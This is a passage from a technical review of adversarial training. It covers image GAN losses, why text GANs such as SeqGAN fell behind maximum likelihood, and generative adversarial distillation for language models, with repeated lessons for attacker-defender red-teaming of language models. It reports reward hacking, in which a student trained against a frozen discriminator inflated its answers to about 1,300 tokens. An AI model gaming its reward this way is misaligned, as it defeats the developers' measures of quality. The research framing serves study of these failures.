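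Recall, an estimate of how much of the real variety a generator covers, was 0.59 on 64-pixel ImageNet, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN, and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. A GAN that covers every mode of Stacked MNIST therefore may not capture all the variety in photographs.

These results show that a GAN can train stably and cover 1,000 known modes without StyleGAN2's special features, but not whether training converges from an arbitrary start. The paired loss with $R_1$ alone diverged even though it meets the theorem's conditions for local convergence. R3GAN also remains sensitive to its settings. Training starts with penalties ten times their final strength, and applying them only once every eight batches, a common way to save computation, made training fail completely on Stacked MNIST.

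Later papers have used R3GAN's loss in new settings, with mixed results. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) uses an approximate version on 256-pixel ImageNet, a resolution Huang and colleagues had not tried. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

### GAN losses in 2026

*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) lists GANs as the second of four families that have dominated image generation, followed by diffusion models and autoregressive transformers. Current image and video systems often use the GAN loss to make a diffusion model faster. Distillation trains a student model to produce in one or a few steps what its teacher produces in many, and a discriminator compares the student's output with real images or the teacher's output.

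*NitroFusion2* (2026) still uses the 2014 objective for this. Its discriminator is a frozen, pretrained diffusion model with small trainable parts attached. The method adds noise to both the reference images and the student's images before comparing them, which makes the two distributions overlap, as instance noise does in the Dirac-GAN. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes this frozen design as common practice and uses it to reduce an eight-step model to two steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes similar methods for video, including APT, which generates a video in a single step.

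Many of these systems combine the GAN loss with other losses, but *ROAD* (2026) trains one-step text-to-image models with an adversarial loss alone. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) uses an adversarial objective to improve models after their ordinary training.

The GAN loss is helpful here but not necessary. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) produced detailed images in four steps without one. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) used a different method and reached an FID of 1.29 on 256-pixel ImageNet in a single step.

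Starting from a trained model may make adversarial training easier, because the convergence theorems apply only near an equilibrium, but a trained model isn't always near one. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that a model with an FID of 2.59 in normal use scored 291.59 when it had to produce an image in one step. Training with a non-adversarial loss then turned it into a working one-step generator. Attackers and defenders also start from trained language models, so they skip the phase in which a generator produces only noise, but they may still start far from the equilibrium of their new game.

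## SeqGAN and why text GANs fell behind maximum likelihood

Text GANs are a closer precedent for attacker-defender training than image GANs, because text generators choose words, as an attacker does. Most text GANs started from a language model trained by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which raises the probability the model gives to each next word of real text. Researchers hoped adversarial training would then improve the model, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) found that it generally made the model worse.

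Researchers hoped text GANs would avoid a problem called exposure bias. During maximum-likelihood training, a model predicts each word from the real words before it, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. A GAN's generator learns from its own output, so this mismatch doesn't arise.

### Why the gradient stops at a sampled word

Suppose a generator with a three-word vocabulary fills the gap in "The ___ barked". It gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "rain" 0.2. To sample a word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "cat" if the number is below 0.5, "dog" if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and "rain" if it is higher.

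The generator outputs "cat" if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the probability of "cat", and "dog" otherwise. If the number is 0.45 and a small change in the generator's weights lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.49, the word is still "cat", so the discriminator's score doesn't change. The output switches to "dog" only when the probability falls below 0.45. As a function of the weights, the output is a staircase, flat on every step and with no defined slope at the edges. *RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) states formally that the derivative of the sampled word with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere, so the chain rule multiplies the discriminator's gradient by zero.

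The discriminator's gradient with respect to its input does exist. If the vector (1, 0, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog", the gradient may well point from the first toward the second. But a small step in that direction leads to something like (0.95, 0.05, 0), which isn't a word.

The average score, unlike the sampled word, changes smoothly with the weights. If the discriminator gives the three sentences 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.39. The generator computes a raw score for each word, then turns these raw scores into probabilities. The derivative of the average with respect to a word's raw score is the word's probability times the difference between its sentence's discriminator score and the average. This is +0.153 for "dog", −0.095 for "cat" and −0.058 for "rain".

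A policy gradient estimates these numbers from samples because there are too many possible sentences to score each one. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about $10^{74}$ sentences of 20 words. The estimates are noisy even in the tiny example. For the raw score of "dog", a single sample gives an estimate of 0.63 if the word is "dog", −0.06 if it is "cat" and −0.03 if it is "rain". The expected value is the correct 0.153, but the standard deviation is 0.31, and 70% of samples give an estimate with the wrong sign.

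### SeqGAN

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, were the first to train a text GAN this way. Their generator was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence one token at a time. Training went as follows:

1. The generator learns from real text by maximum likelihood until it stops improving.
2. The discriminator learns to tell real sentences from the generator's.
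3. The generator writes new sentences, and a policy gradient makes a word more likely the higher the discriminator scores the sentences that contain it.
4. The discriminator trains on fresh generated sentences and an equal number of real ones. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

The discriminator can judge only complete sentences, and one score for 20 words doesn't show which of them were good. Yu and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo rollouts. After each word $y_t$, the generator completes the sentence $N$ times, and the word's reward is the average score of the completions:

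$$Q(y_{1:t-1},\, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big)$$

Here $y_{1:t-1}$ is the text before the word, and each $y^{(n)}_{1:T}$ is a full sentence that begins with this text and the word. If four completions of "The dog" score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, "dog" gets their average, 0.65. The last word needs no rollout because the sentence is already complete, so a 20-word sentence requires $19N$ extra completions.

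Nobody knows the distribution of real text, so Yu and colleagues also made an artificial language. They gave an LSTM random weights, called it the oracle, and used it to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. Each trained model produced 100,000 sequences, and the oracle computed their negative log-likelihood, which is lower for sequences to which the oracle assigns higher probability.

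| Method | Negative log-likelihood under the oracle |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU as the reward | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

Scheduled sampling, an older remedy for exposure bias, gradually replaces the real preceding words with the model's own. BLEU measures word overlap with reference texts. Nie and colleagues later reported that the oracle's sequences score 5.750, so SeqGAN closed about 9% of the gap between maximum likelihood and real data.

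Results on real text looked better. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each poem was written by a person or a machine. They attributed 60% of the real poems to a person, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the maximum-likelihood model's.

SeqGAN's training was sensitive to the update schedule and even more sensitive to pretraining. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then gave it misleading rewards. When the generator was pretrained for only 20 passes through the data, far too few for convergence, its text was nearly random. The discriminator classified almost all of it as fake with high confidence, so nearly every word received the same low reward and the generator had little to learn from.

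### Three other routes

**Relaxing the choice of word.** Nie and colleagues avoided the policy gradient by giving the discriminator a blend of words instead of a single one. They first rewrite sampling in an equivalent form: add random noise $g_i = -\log(-\log U_i)$ to each word's raw score $o_i$, where $U_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the word with the highest total. This noise follows the Gumbel distribution, and the procedure picks every word with exactly its original probability. The randomness now sits in $g$, apart from the weights, and only the picking still has no gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth approximation:

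$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta(o+g)\big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. In the example, the raw scores can be the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the noise added to them is 0.2, 1.1 and 0, "dog" has the highest total. With $\beta = 1$ the discriminator receives the blend (0.357, 0.526, 0.117), and with $\beta = 10$ it receives (0.02, 0.98, 0.00), which is almost a real word. But the variance of the gradient grows with $\beta^2$, so it is a hundred times higher with $\beta = 10$ than with $\beta = 1$. RelGAN starts with $\beta = 1$ and raises it during training to a maximum that the developer chooses. A higher maximum made the sentences more varied but worse.

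*A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) traces the idea to an earlier GAN by Kusner and Hernández-Lobato, which did no better than a pretrained LSTM. RelGAN also had a stronger generator with a relational memory, a discriminator that represented each sentence with 64 sets of word vectors, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's paired loss. RelGAN scored 6.680 on the oracle test. When Nie and colleagues replaced the relaxation with a plain policy gradient, the gradient was too noisy for the generator to improve after pretraining.

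**Matching features.** In TextGAN, which Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, the generator doesn't try to fool the discriminator's final verdict. It tries to give its sentences the same distribution of internal features, the numbers from which the discriminator computes that verdict. The loss is the maximum mean discrepancy

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

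where $x$ and $x'$ are features of real sentences, $y$ and $y'$ are features of generated ones, and $k$ is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose real text has ten equally common and very different kinds of sentence. A generator that covers all ten gets 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. One that covers five gets 0.1, and one that always writes the same sentence gets 0.9. The second term penalizes repetition directly, so the method should prevent mode collapse.

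It didn't do so reliably. In the news-text benchmark results that Caccia and colleagues list, TextGAN's sentences were nearly identical. One possible reason is that a batch may contain too few sentences to represent a distribution over so many features, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018) instead matches features with a version of the earth-mover distance.

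**Rewarding every word.** The third route kept the policy gradient but dropped pretraining. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, trained ScratchGAN with a discriminator that scores a sentence after each new word. The word at position $t$ earns $r_t = 2D - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the generator maximizes

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\,r_s$$

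The best $\gamma$ on news text was 0.23, so the reward two words later counts for only about 5%, and a word's credit comes mostly from its own reward and the next word's. Even a bad sentence usually begins with a few plausible words, so the generator gets useful rewards before it can write a whole plausible sentence.

Large batches of 512 or 768 sentences reduced the noise and gave the largest single improvement. Regularizing the discriminator also helped. None of ScratchGAN's 50 training runs, each from a different random seed, diverged or collapsed. In the best settings for news text, the discriminator's learning rate was about 98 times the generator's, which fits the theorem of Heusel and colleagues better than their own image experiments did. Training with five discriminator steps per generator step failed. Training against past versions of the opponent, which should help when the players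 cycle, did no better than training a single generator and discriminator.

ScratchGAN's sentences were about as close to real ones as a maximum-likelihood model's, or slightly closer, on a text version of FID that compares sentence embeddings. Its perplexity on news text was 154, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for a random model. A perplexity of 42 means the model is as uncertain about the next word of real text as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that this test favors maximum likelihood, which trains for exactly this goal, but the gap is still large.

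### Measures that overlook lost variety

Most of the early gains were in BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. BLEU-4 covers sequences of up to four words, and BLEU-5 up to five. Researchers designed BLEU to score a machine translation against a few correct translations. Those evaluating text GANs used a whole test set as the reference, so a model that only repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score.

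Self-BLEU was meant to fill this gap. It compares each sentence a model generates with the model's other sentences, so a high value means the model repeats itself. But it measures only shared wording. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) reports an experiment that removed whole topics from a sample of real sentences sorted by topic. Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the missing topics, while a distance computed from sentence embeddings rose sharply.

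BLEU is also a poor measure of quality. Semeniuta and colleagues compared a language model with a GAN that had nearly the same BLEU-4 score (0.197 for the language model and 0.204 for the GAN). People rated the language model's sentences 3.37 out of 5 and the GAN's, which included "a little girl is wearing dogss", 1.4. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real text at 20.73, although its sentences made little sense.

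Earlier papers had reported only their best run, which inflated the gains further. Semeniuta and colleagues tried 100 settings for each model, then retrained each with its best setting seven times. The GANs' results varied far more than the language model's, and the best result in a search usually came from a lucky random seed.

With these precautions, no GAN was convincingly better than the language model. The simplest version of SeqGAN came closest, with a human rating of 3.49 against the language model's 3.37, but the difference was within the margin of error. A new language model trained on SeqGAN's output also predicted real text worse than one trained on the original language model's output, which suggests that SeqGAN had lost variety. When Semeniuta and colleagues selected settings by embedding distance, the best learning rate for the generator was the lowest they tried, which left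 the pretrained model almost unchanged.

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage from adversarial training by computing how many bits a model needs to encode each character of real text. SeqGAN needed 1.85 bits after pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, and the number kept rising as training went on. The best language models of the time needed 1.19.

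The oracle test shares BLEU's flaw of rewarding a model for repeating one probable sequence. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) repeated the test in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*. SeqGAN again beat maximum likelihood on the original measure, scoring 163.2 against 167.0 (summed over 20 tokens; lower is better). But on the Bhattacharyya distance, which rises when a model writes improbable sequences or misses probable ones, SeqGAN was further from the oracle, at 10.1 against 7.1.

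### The temperature sweep

Temperature is a simple control for trading variety against quality in a language model's output. A temperature of $\alpha$ changes each word's probability $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/\alpha}$. Temperatures below 1 make likely words more likely, and temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "rain" change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

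Comparing two models at a single temperature can therefore be misleading. For example, suppose a language has four good sentences, all equally common, and many bad ones. A maximum-likelihood model gives each good sentence a probability of 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over 20 bad ones. A GAN that has collapsed onto two of the good sentences gives each of them 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over ten bad ones. For simplicity, temperature here acts on whole sentences.

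| Model | Temperature | Share of good sentences | Chance that two samples are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

At temperature 1, the GAN writes better sentences and the maximum-likelihood model writes more varied ones, so a paper that reports only quality would rank the GAN first. Lowering the maximum-likelihood model's temperature to 0.5 makes it better than the GAN on both counts. Raising the GAN's temperature to 2 leaves it with only 57% good sentences and an 18% chance of repetition, both worse than maximum likelihood at 1. Changing the temperature also can't restore the two sentences that the GAN no longer produces.

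Caccia and colleagues ran this comparison on real models, applying the temperature to each token. On the oracle test, the maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74. At temperature 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than every GAN they listed and better than real data, which scored 5.750. Beating real data on this measure only means that a model avoids the less probable sequences that the oracle also produces.

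On news text, they compared BLEU-5 with Self-BLEU-5:

| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Maximum likelihood at temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN gives its generator access to the discriminator's internal features. Maximum likelihood beats both LeakGAN and TextGAN even when sampled at a single temperature. SeqGAN's text is more varied than maximum likelihood's at that temperature but much worse in quality, so comparing the two requires a range of temperatures. Across that range, maximum likelihood produced better text than every GAN tested at every level of variety.

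The result doesn't depend only on BLEU. Caccia and colleagues also measured the quality of generated sentences by the probability a separate language model assigned to them, and their variety by training a language model on them and testing it on real text. These measures ranked the methods in the same order. The researchers also tried to make the GANs competitive by combining the best ideas from several papers into one system and searching 300 settings for it, six times as many as for maximum likelihood.

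There are two partial exceptions. In de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' own sweep, ScratchGAN was slightly ahead on embedding distance, although maximum likelihood produced more varied text on the language-model measures. RelGAN beat its maximum-likelihood baseline on news text in both BLEU-5 (0.265 against 0.126) and the probability it gave to real sentences. People also preferred its output, but they rated one sentence at a time, so they couldn't notice repetition across sentences. RelGAN also had a relational memory while the baseline was an LSTM, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adversarial training.

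### Why likelihood won

Noisy gradients and sparse rewards explain why text GANs couldn't learn from scratch. ScratchGAN overcame both and trained reliably, but its perplexity was almost four times that of maximum likelihood. Sparse rewards seem to matter even less once a generator has been pretrained. Semeniuta and colleagues tested SeqGAN with one score per sentence, a score per word and rollouts, and people rated the first version highest. This evidence is limited because the selected settings hardly changed the pretrained models.

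An overly strong discriminator is also mainly a problem early in training. Nie and colleagues saw the discriminator's loss fall close to its minimum within a few iterations in GANs with LSTM generators. But a confident discriminator can still be useful for policy-gradient training, which needs only differences between the scores of generated sentences. If one generated sentence scores 0.02 and another 0.01, subtracting the average and rescaling recovers a usable signal, unless the difference is noise.

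The best explanation for the remaining gap is that maximum likelihood provides a much better training signal. Suppose the real sentence is "The dog barked" and, after "The", the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "cat" 0.5 and "rain" 0.2. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the raw scores is then $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for "dog", −0.5 for "cat" and −0.2 for "rain". This gradient is exact for that sentence and covers the entire vocabulary at every position. Computing it doesn't require sampling from the model or training a second network first.

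De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that maximum likelihood is itself a policy gradient with a particular reward, the ratio of the real to the generated probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\,\nabla\log p_g(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla\log p_g(x)\big]$$

An optimal discriminator gives the ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_g = D^*/(1-D^*)$, so a text GAN that used this ratio as its reward could in principle follow the same gradient as maximum likelihood. In practice, its generator would have to produce the sentences itself. Suppose a sentence makes up one in a thousand real sentences but only one in a million of the generator's. Its reward should be 1,000, but the generator has to write about a million sentences to produce it once. With maximum likelihood, the same sentence appears about once in every thousand training sentences.

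SeqGAN also uses $D$ itself as the reward, which can't exceed 1. The rare sentence would get 0.999 instead of 1,000, while a sentence that the generator already writes as often as it should would get 0.5. With so little extra reward for what is missing, the generator mostly reinforces what it already writes. Consistent with this, Caccia and colleagues saw variety fall sharply as soon as adversarial training began. In Montahaei and colleagues' test, MaliGAN, a text GAN whose reward is based on the ratio, had a distance of 8.5, compared with 7.1 for maximum likelihood and 10.1 for SeqGAN.

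Exposure bias turned out to be the smaller problem. It should do the most harm in long texts, but Caccia and colleagues found that maximum likelihood also outperformed GANs on the longer sentences of news text. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) still described the benefits of GANs for text as "rather unclear".

### Which explanations hold for a pretrained language model

All these experiments used small networks, mostly LSTMs, trained on at most a few million sentences, so any conclusion about today's language models is an inference. Sampling a word still blocks the gradient at any model size. Gumbel-softmax could avoid this in principle, but the defender would have to read blends of words during training, and developers would need access to the internals of both the defender and the judge.

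A pretrained attacker largely avoids the cold start because it writes fluent prompts from the beginning and doesn't have to learn grammar through rewards. But if the defender resisted every attack, the attacker would still have nothing to learn from.

Noise and sparse rewards remain problems because a judge typically gives one score for a whole response. Larger batches should help, as they did for ScratchGAN, and GRPO removes some of the noise by comparing responses within a group.

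Text GANs lost mainly because maximum likelihood could learn directly from millions of correct examples. It has no equivalent advantage in attacker-defender training. Developers can collect old attacks and train on them, but no dataset contains the attacks that will work against a defender that is still changing. An attacker has to find those by trial and error, so the failure of text GANs is weak evidence against attacker-defender training. Learned discriminators for language models have returned since 2025, and the failure of text GANs is weak evidence against them too.

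The loss of variety is a more serious warning. An attacker's reward is normally bounded, like SeqGAN's, and is no higher for a kind of attack that the attacker rarely tries. Low learning rates kept the best-performing text GANs close to their pretrained models. A KL penalty has a similar effect, so it may help an attacker keep the variety it starts with.

These evaluation lessons also apply to attackers. An attacker may reach a higher attack success rate (the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful) just by repeating its best attack, as a language model repeats itself at low temperature. Comparing two attackers fairly would mean sampling each at several temperatures and comparing their success rates at equal variety. Self-BLEU alone would be a poor measure of variety, since an attacker could word its prompts in many ways and still leave out whole categories of attack.

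## Generative adversarial distillation, a learned discriminator for language models

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (November 2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research used GAN training for distillation, in which a small pretrained language model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. They got better results than with ordinary fine-tuning. They assumed that developers can read the teacher's answers but not its word probabilities, as with most commercial models.

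The usual method in this situation is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which trains the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers. The student never trains on its own output, so exposure bias returns. In generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student also generates its own answers, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the teacher's.

### The game between student and discriminator

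The discriminator $D$ starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. A higher number means the answer looks more like the teacher's. If $y_t$ is the teacher's answer to prompt $x$ and $G(x)$ is the student's, the objective is

$$\max_G \min_D\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(G(x))\big)\right]$$

The discriminator uses Jolicoeur-Martineau's paired loss, as R3GAN does, but without R3GAN's gradient penalties. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 3 and the student's scores 1, and 0.69 if both score the same.

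Sampling words blocks the gradient, as it did for SeqGAN, so GAD trains the student with $D(G(x))$ as a reward. GRPO compares eight answers to each prompt, with a weak KL penalty. Unlike SeqGAN's reward, which was a probability, GAD's raw score can fall below 0, so it can still rank eight answers that all look unlike the teacher's.

Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and trained on these data in three passes. The first pass was a warmup, in which the student was fine-tuned on the answers of the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, while the discriminator learned to tell the two models' answers apart. In the other two passes, the student and discriminator trained against each other.

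Warming up both the student and the discriminator mattered. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full warmup, on a scale explained below. Without its own warmup it scored 49.7, because the discriminator could too easily tell its outputs from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warmup it scored 49.0, slightly below SeqKD's 49.2, because an untrained discriminator gave little useful feedback to a student that had already been warmed up. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9 to 47.8. The old advice to keep the two networks evenly matched seems to hold for language models too.

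### How much better than fine-tuning?

For each test prompt, the language model GPT-4o wrote a reference answer, then rated both its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's share of the two ratings, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table compares results on LMSYS-Chat prompts with the average over three other prompt collections that the students hadn't trained on.

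| Student | LMSYS: before | LMSYS: SeqKD | LMSYS: GAD | Others: SeqKD | Others: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

The teacher scored 51.7 on LMSYS-Chat, so the largest student reached its level. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers to SeqKD's more often than the reverse.

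Longer answers may explain part of the gain. The 14B student's LMSYS-Chat answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, against 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. The GPT-4o rating prompt included level of detail as a criterion, which favors longer answers. For each experiment, Chi and colleagues also chose the saved model with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length.

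A team at Meta later reran GAD on two students with three other judges (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*). GAD's average lead over SeqKD ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points in these tests. The advantage is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

Matching GAD's results may not require an adversarial game. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded one answer per prompt from the student before any training and paired it with the teacher's. After a short warmup, the student was trained on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the teacher's answer more likely relative to the student's original one. This matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about 4 hours instead of 40.

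Replacing the recorded answers with fresh ones during training lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 49.2 to as low as 47.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the fresh answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's. They expect their method to weaken as students approach the teacher's ability. GAD therefore shows that adversarial training can work for text, but not that a small student needs it.

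### Freezing the discriminator

Most training with a learned reward uses a fixed reward model. Chi and colleagues tested GAD with a fixed discriminator. They warmed up a student for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it.

After about 300 steps, the student was reward hacking. Its answers grew to up to 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. With a co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

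A likely reason is that the frozen discriminator was trained on answers from only one version of the student. If greater length helped identify the teacher among those answers, the discriminator had no training examples showing that 1,300 tokens was too long. A co-trained discriminator is trained on such long answers at the next update, labeled as the student's, and learns to score them lower. The comparison covers only one setup and uses length as its sign of hacking. The co-trained student's answers also became longer than the teacher's, so co-training limited the drift but did not remove it.

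Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, found the same failure in a video generator. With a frozen reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Updating the reward model along with the generator didn't solve the problem. The videos first moved more, then became almost still, with motion scores below 20.

The generator in those runs had to reach a fixed score of 0.9, which it never did, so the reward kept pushing it at every step. Su and colleagues changed the target to the score of a real video for the same prompt. The reward then stopped pushing the generator whenever its video scored as high as the real one, which happened on 44% of steps. They also pulled the internal features of each generated video toward those of the real one. Movement then stayed above its original level.

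In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found a related problem with text. Their critic, a language model that reasons before it decides, at first judged whether a single answer came from an expert. As the trained model approached the experts, the critic could only guess, and its random verdicts made training unstable. They then showed the critic an expert answer alongside the model's and allowed it to call a tie. If every answer in a group earns a tie, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model stops changing. Ties thus remove the kind of signal that makes the Dirac-GAN overshoot, without a gradient penalty. The method was 8.2 percentage points more accurate on mathematics problems than the best methods that also lacked an answer checker.

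### The score as a ratio of densities

The best discriminator for GAD has an explicit form. Let $\tau(y|x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and $q(y|x)$ the probability of $y$ among the negatives, the answers that the discriminator learns to score lower. Ma and colleagues proved that the optimal score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and so doesn't affect GRPO.

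This follows from the comparisons in which one model gave answer A and the other gave answer B. Among these, the teacher gave A with probability proportional to $\tau_A q_B$, and the student gave A with probability proportional to $\tau_B q_A$. The paired loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of these odds, $\log\frac{\tau_A q_B}{\tau_B q_A}$, which is the difference between the two answers' log ratios.

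In ordinary GAD, $q$ is the current student's distribution $\pi$, so the correct score changes with every student update. If the student starts to overuse an answer, $q$ rises for that answer and the co-trained discriminator's score for it should fall, even though the discriminator scores only one answer at a time. A fixed judge gives the answer the same score however often the student repeats it.

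The formula also accounts for a small experiment by Chi and colleagues. The teacher was a mixture of bell curves over ten possible outputs, and the student was a single bell curve, too simple to copy it. SeqKD spread the student over all the teacher's modes, while GAD concentrated it on those it could reach. With the optimal discriminator, the student's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

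up to a constant. SeqKD minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$. Suppose a teacher gives answers A and C 49.5% of the time each and the bad answer B 1% of the time, and a limited student has only two options:

| Student's probabilities for A, B, C | $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\Vert\,\pi)$, SeqKD | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)$, GAD |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.36 | 0.91 |
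| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

SeqKD favors the first student, which covers both good answers but gives the bad answer a third of the time. GAD favors the second, which almost always gives A. A student able to match the teacher exactly would minimize both divergences, so the difference matters most when the student is much weaker than the teacher. GAD's preference may be an advantage for a chatbot, since a user needs only one good answer, but it would be a fault for an attacker that should find many kinds of weakness.

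### Keeping old answers

The correct score changes as the student changes, so a discriminator trained only on the latest answers can forget earlier failures. Ma and colleagues keep a pool of the last 4,096 comparisons, which covers about 16 training steps. Each comparison contains a prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool, but the student learns only from fresh answers.

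Their example shows the effect on the score. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the reverse. The gap between the best scores for A and B is

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

If A and B are equally common in the pool, half of the negatives are 20% A and the other half are 50% A, so 35% of all negatives are A and 65% are B. The gap falls to $\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} \approx 2.01$. A still scores higher, but the scores depend less on a single version of the student.

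The smoothing also adds bias. If the student overshoots to 90% A while the pool is unchanged, the correct gap of −0.81 would send it back toward B, but the pooled gap of +0.54 pushes it further toward A. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling makes the reward more accurate only if it reduces noise by more than the bias it adds, which is why a pool of recent answers is safer than one of very old answers.

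In their tests, the pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. The gain appeared in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt collection, although these share prompts and so aren't independent tests. In one run of 748 updates, they also measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's. This accuracy fell below one half six times with GAD, reaching 0.414, and once with the pool, at 0.461.

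The discriminator's average accuracy was 0.89 for GAD and 0.90 with the pool, whereas it would be 0.5 at the equilibrium of a GAN. The students improved even though the discriminator could usually distinguish their answers from the teacher's, so theory about GAN behavior near equilibrium may be of little use for understanding these runs.

The Dirac-GAN also suggests that a pool doesn't stop rotation. Suppose half of the discriminator's gradient comes from the generator's current position and half from its positions over the last 16 steps. The discriminator then reacts late, which pushes the parameters outward. At a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.6% per step, compared with 0.125% without the pool. If this kind of rotation had been GAD's main problem, the pool should have made it worse.

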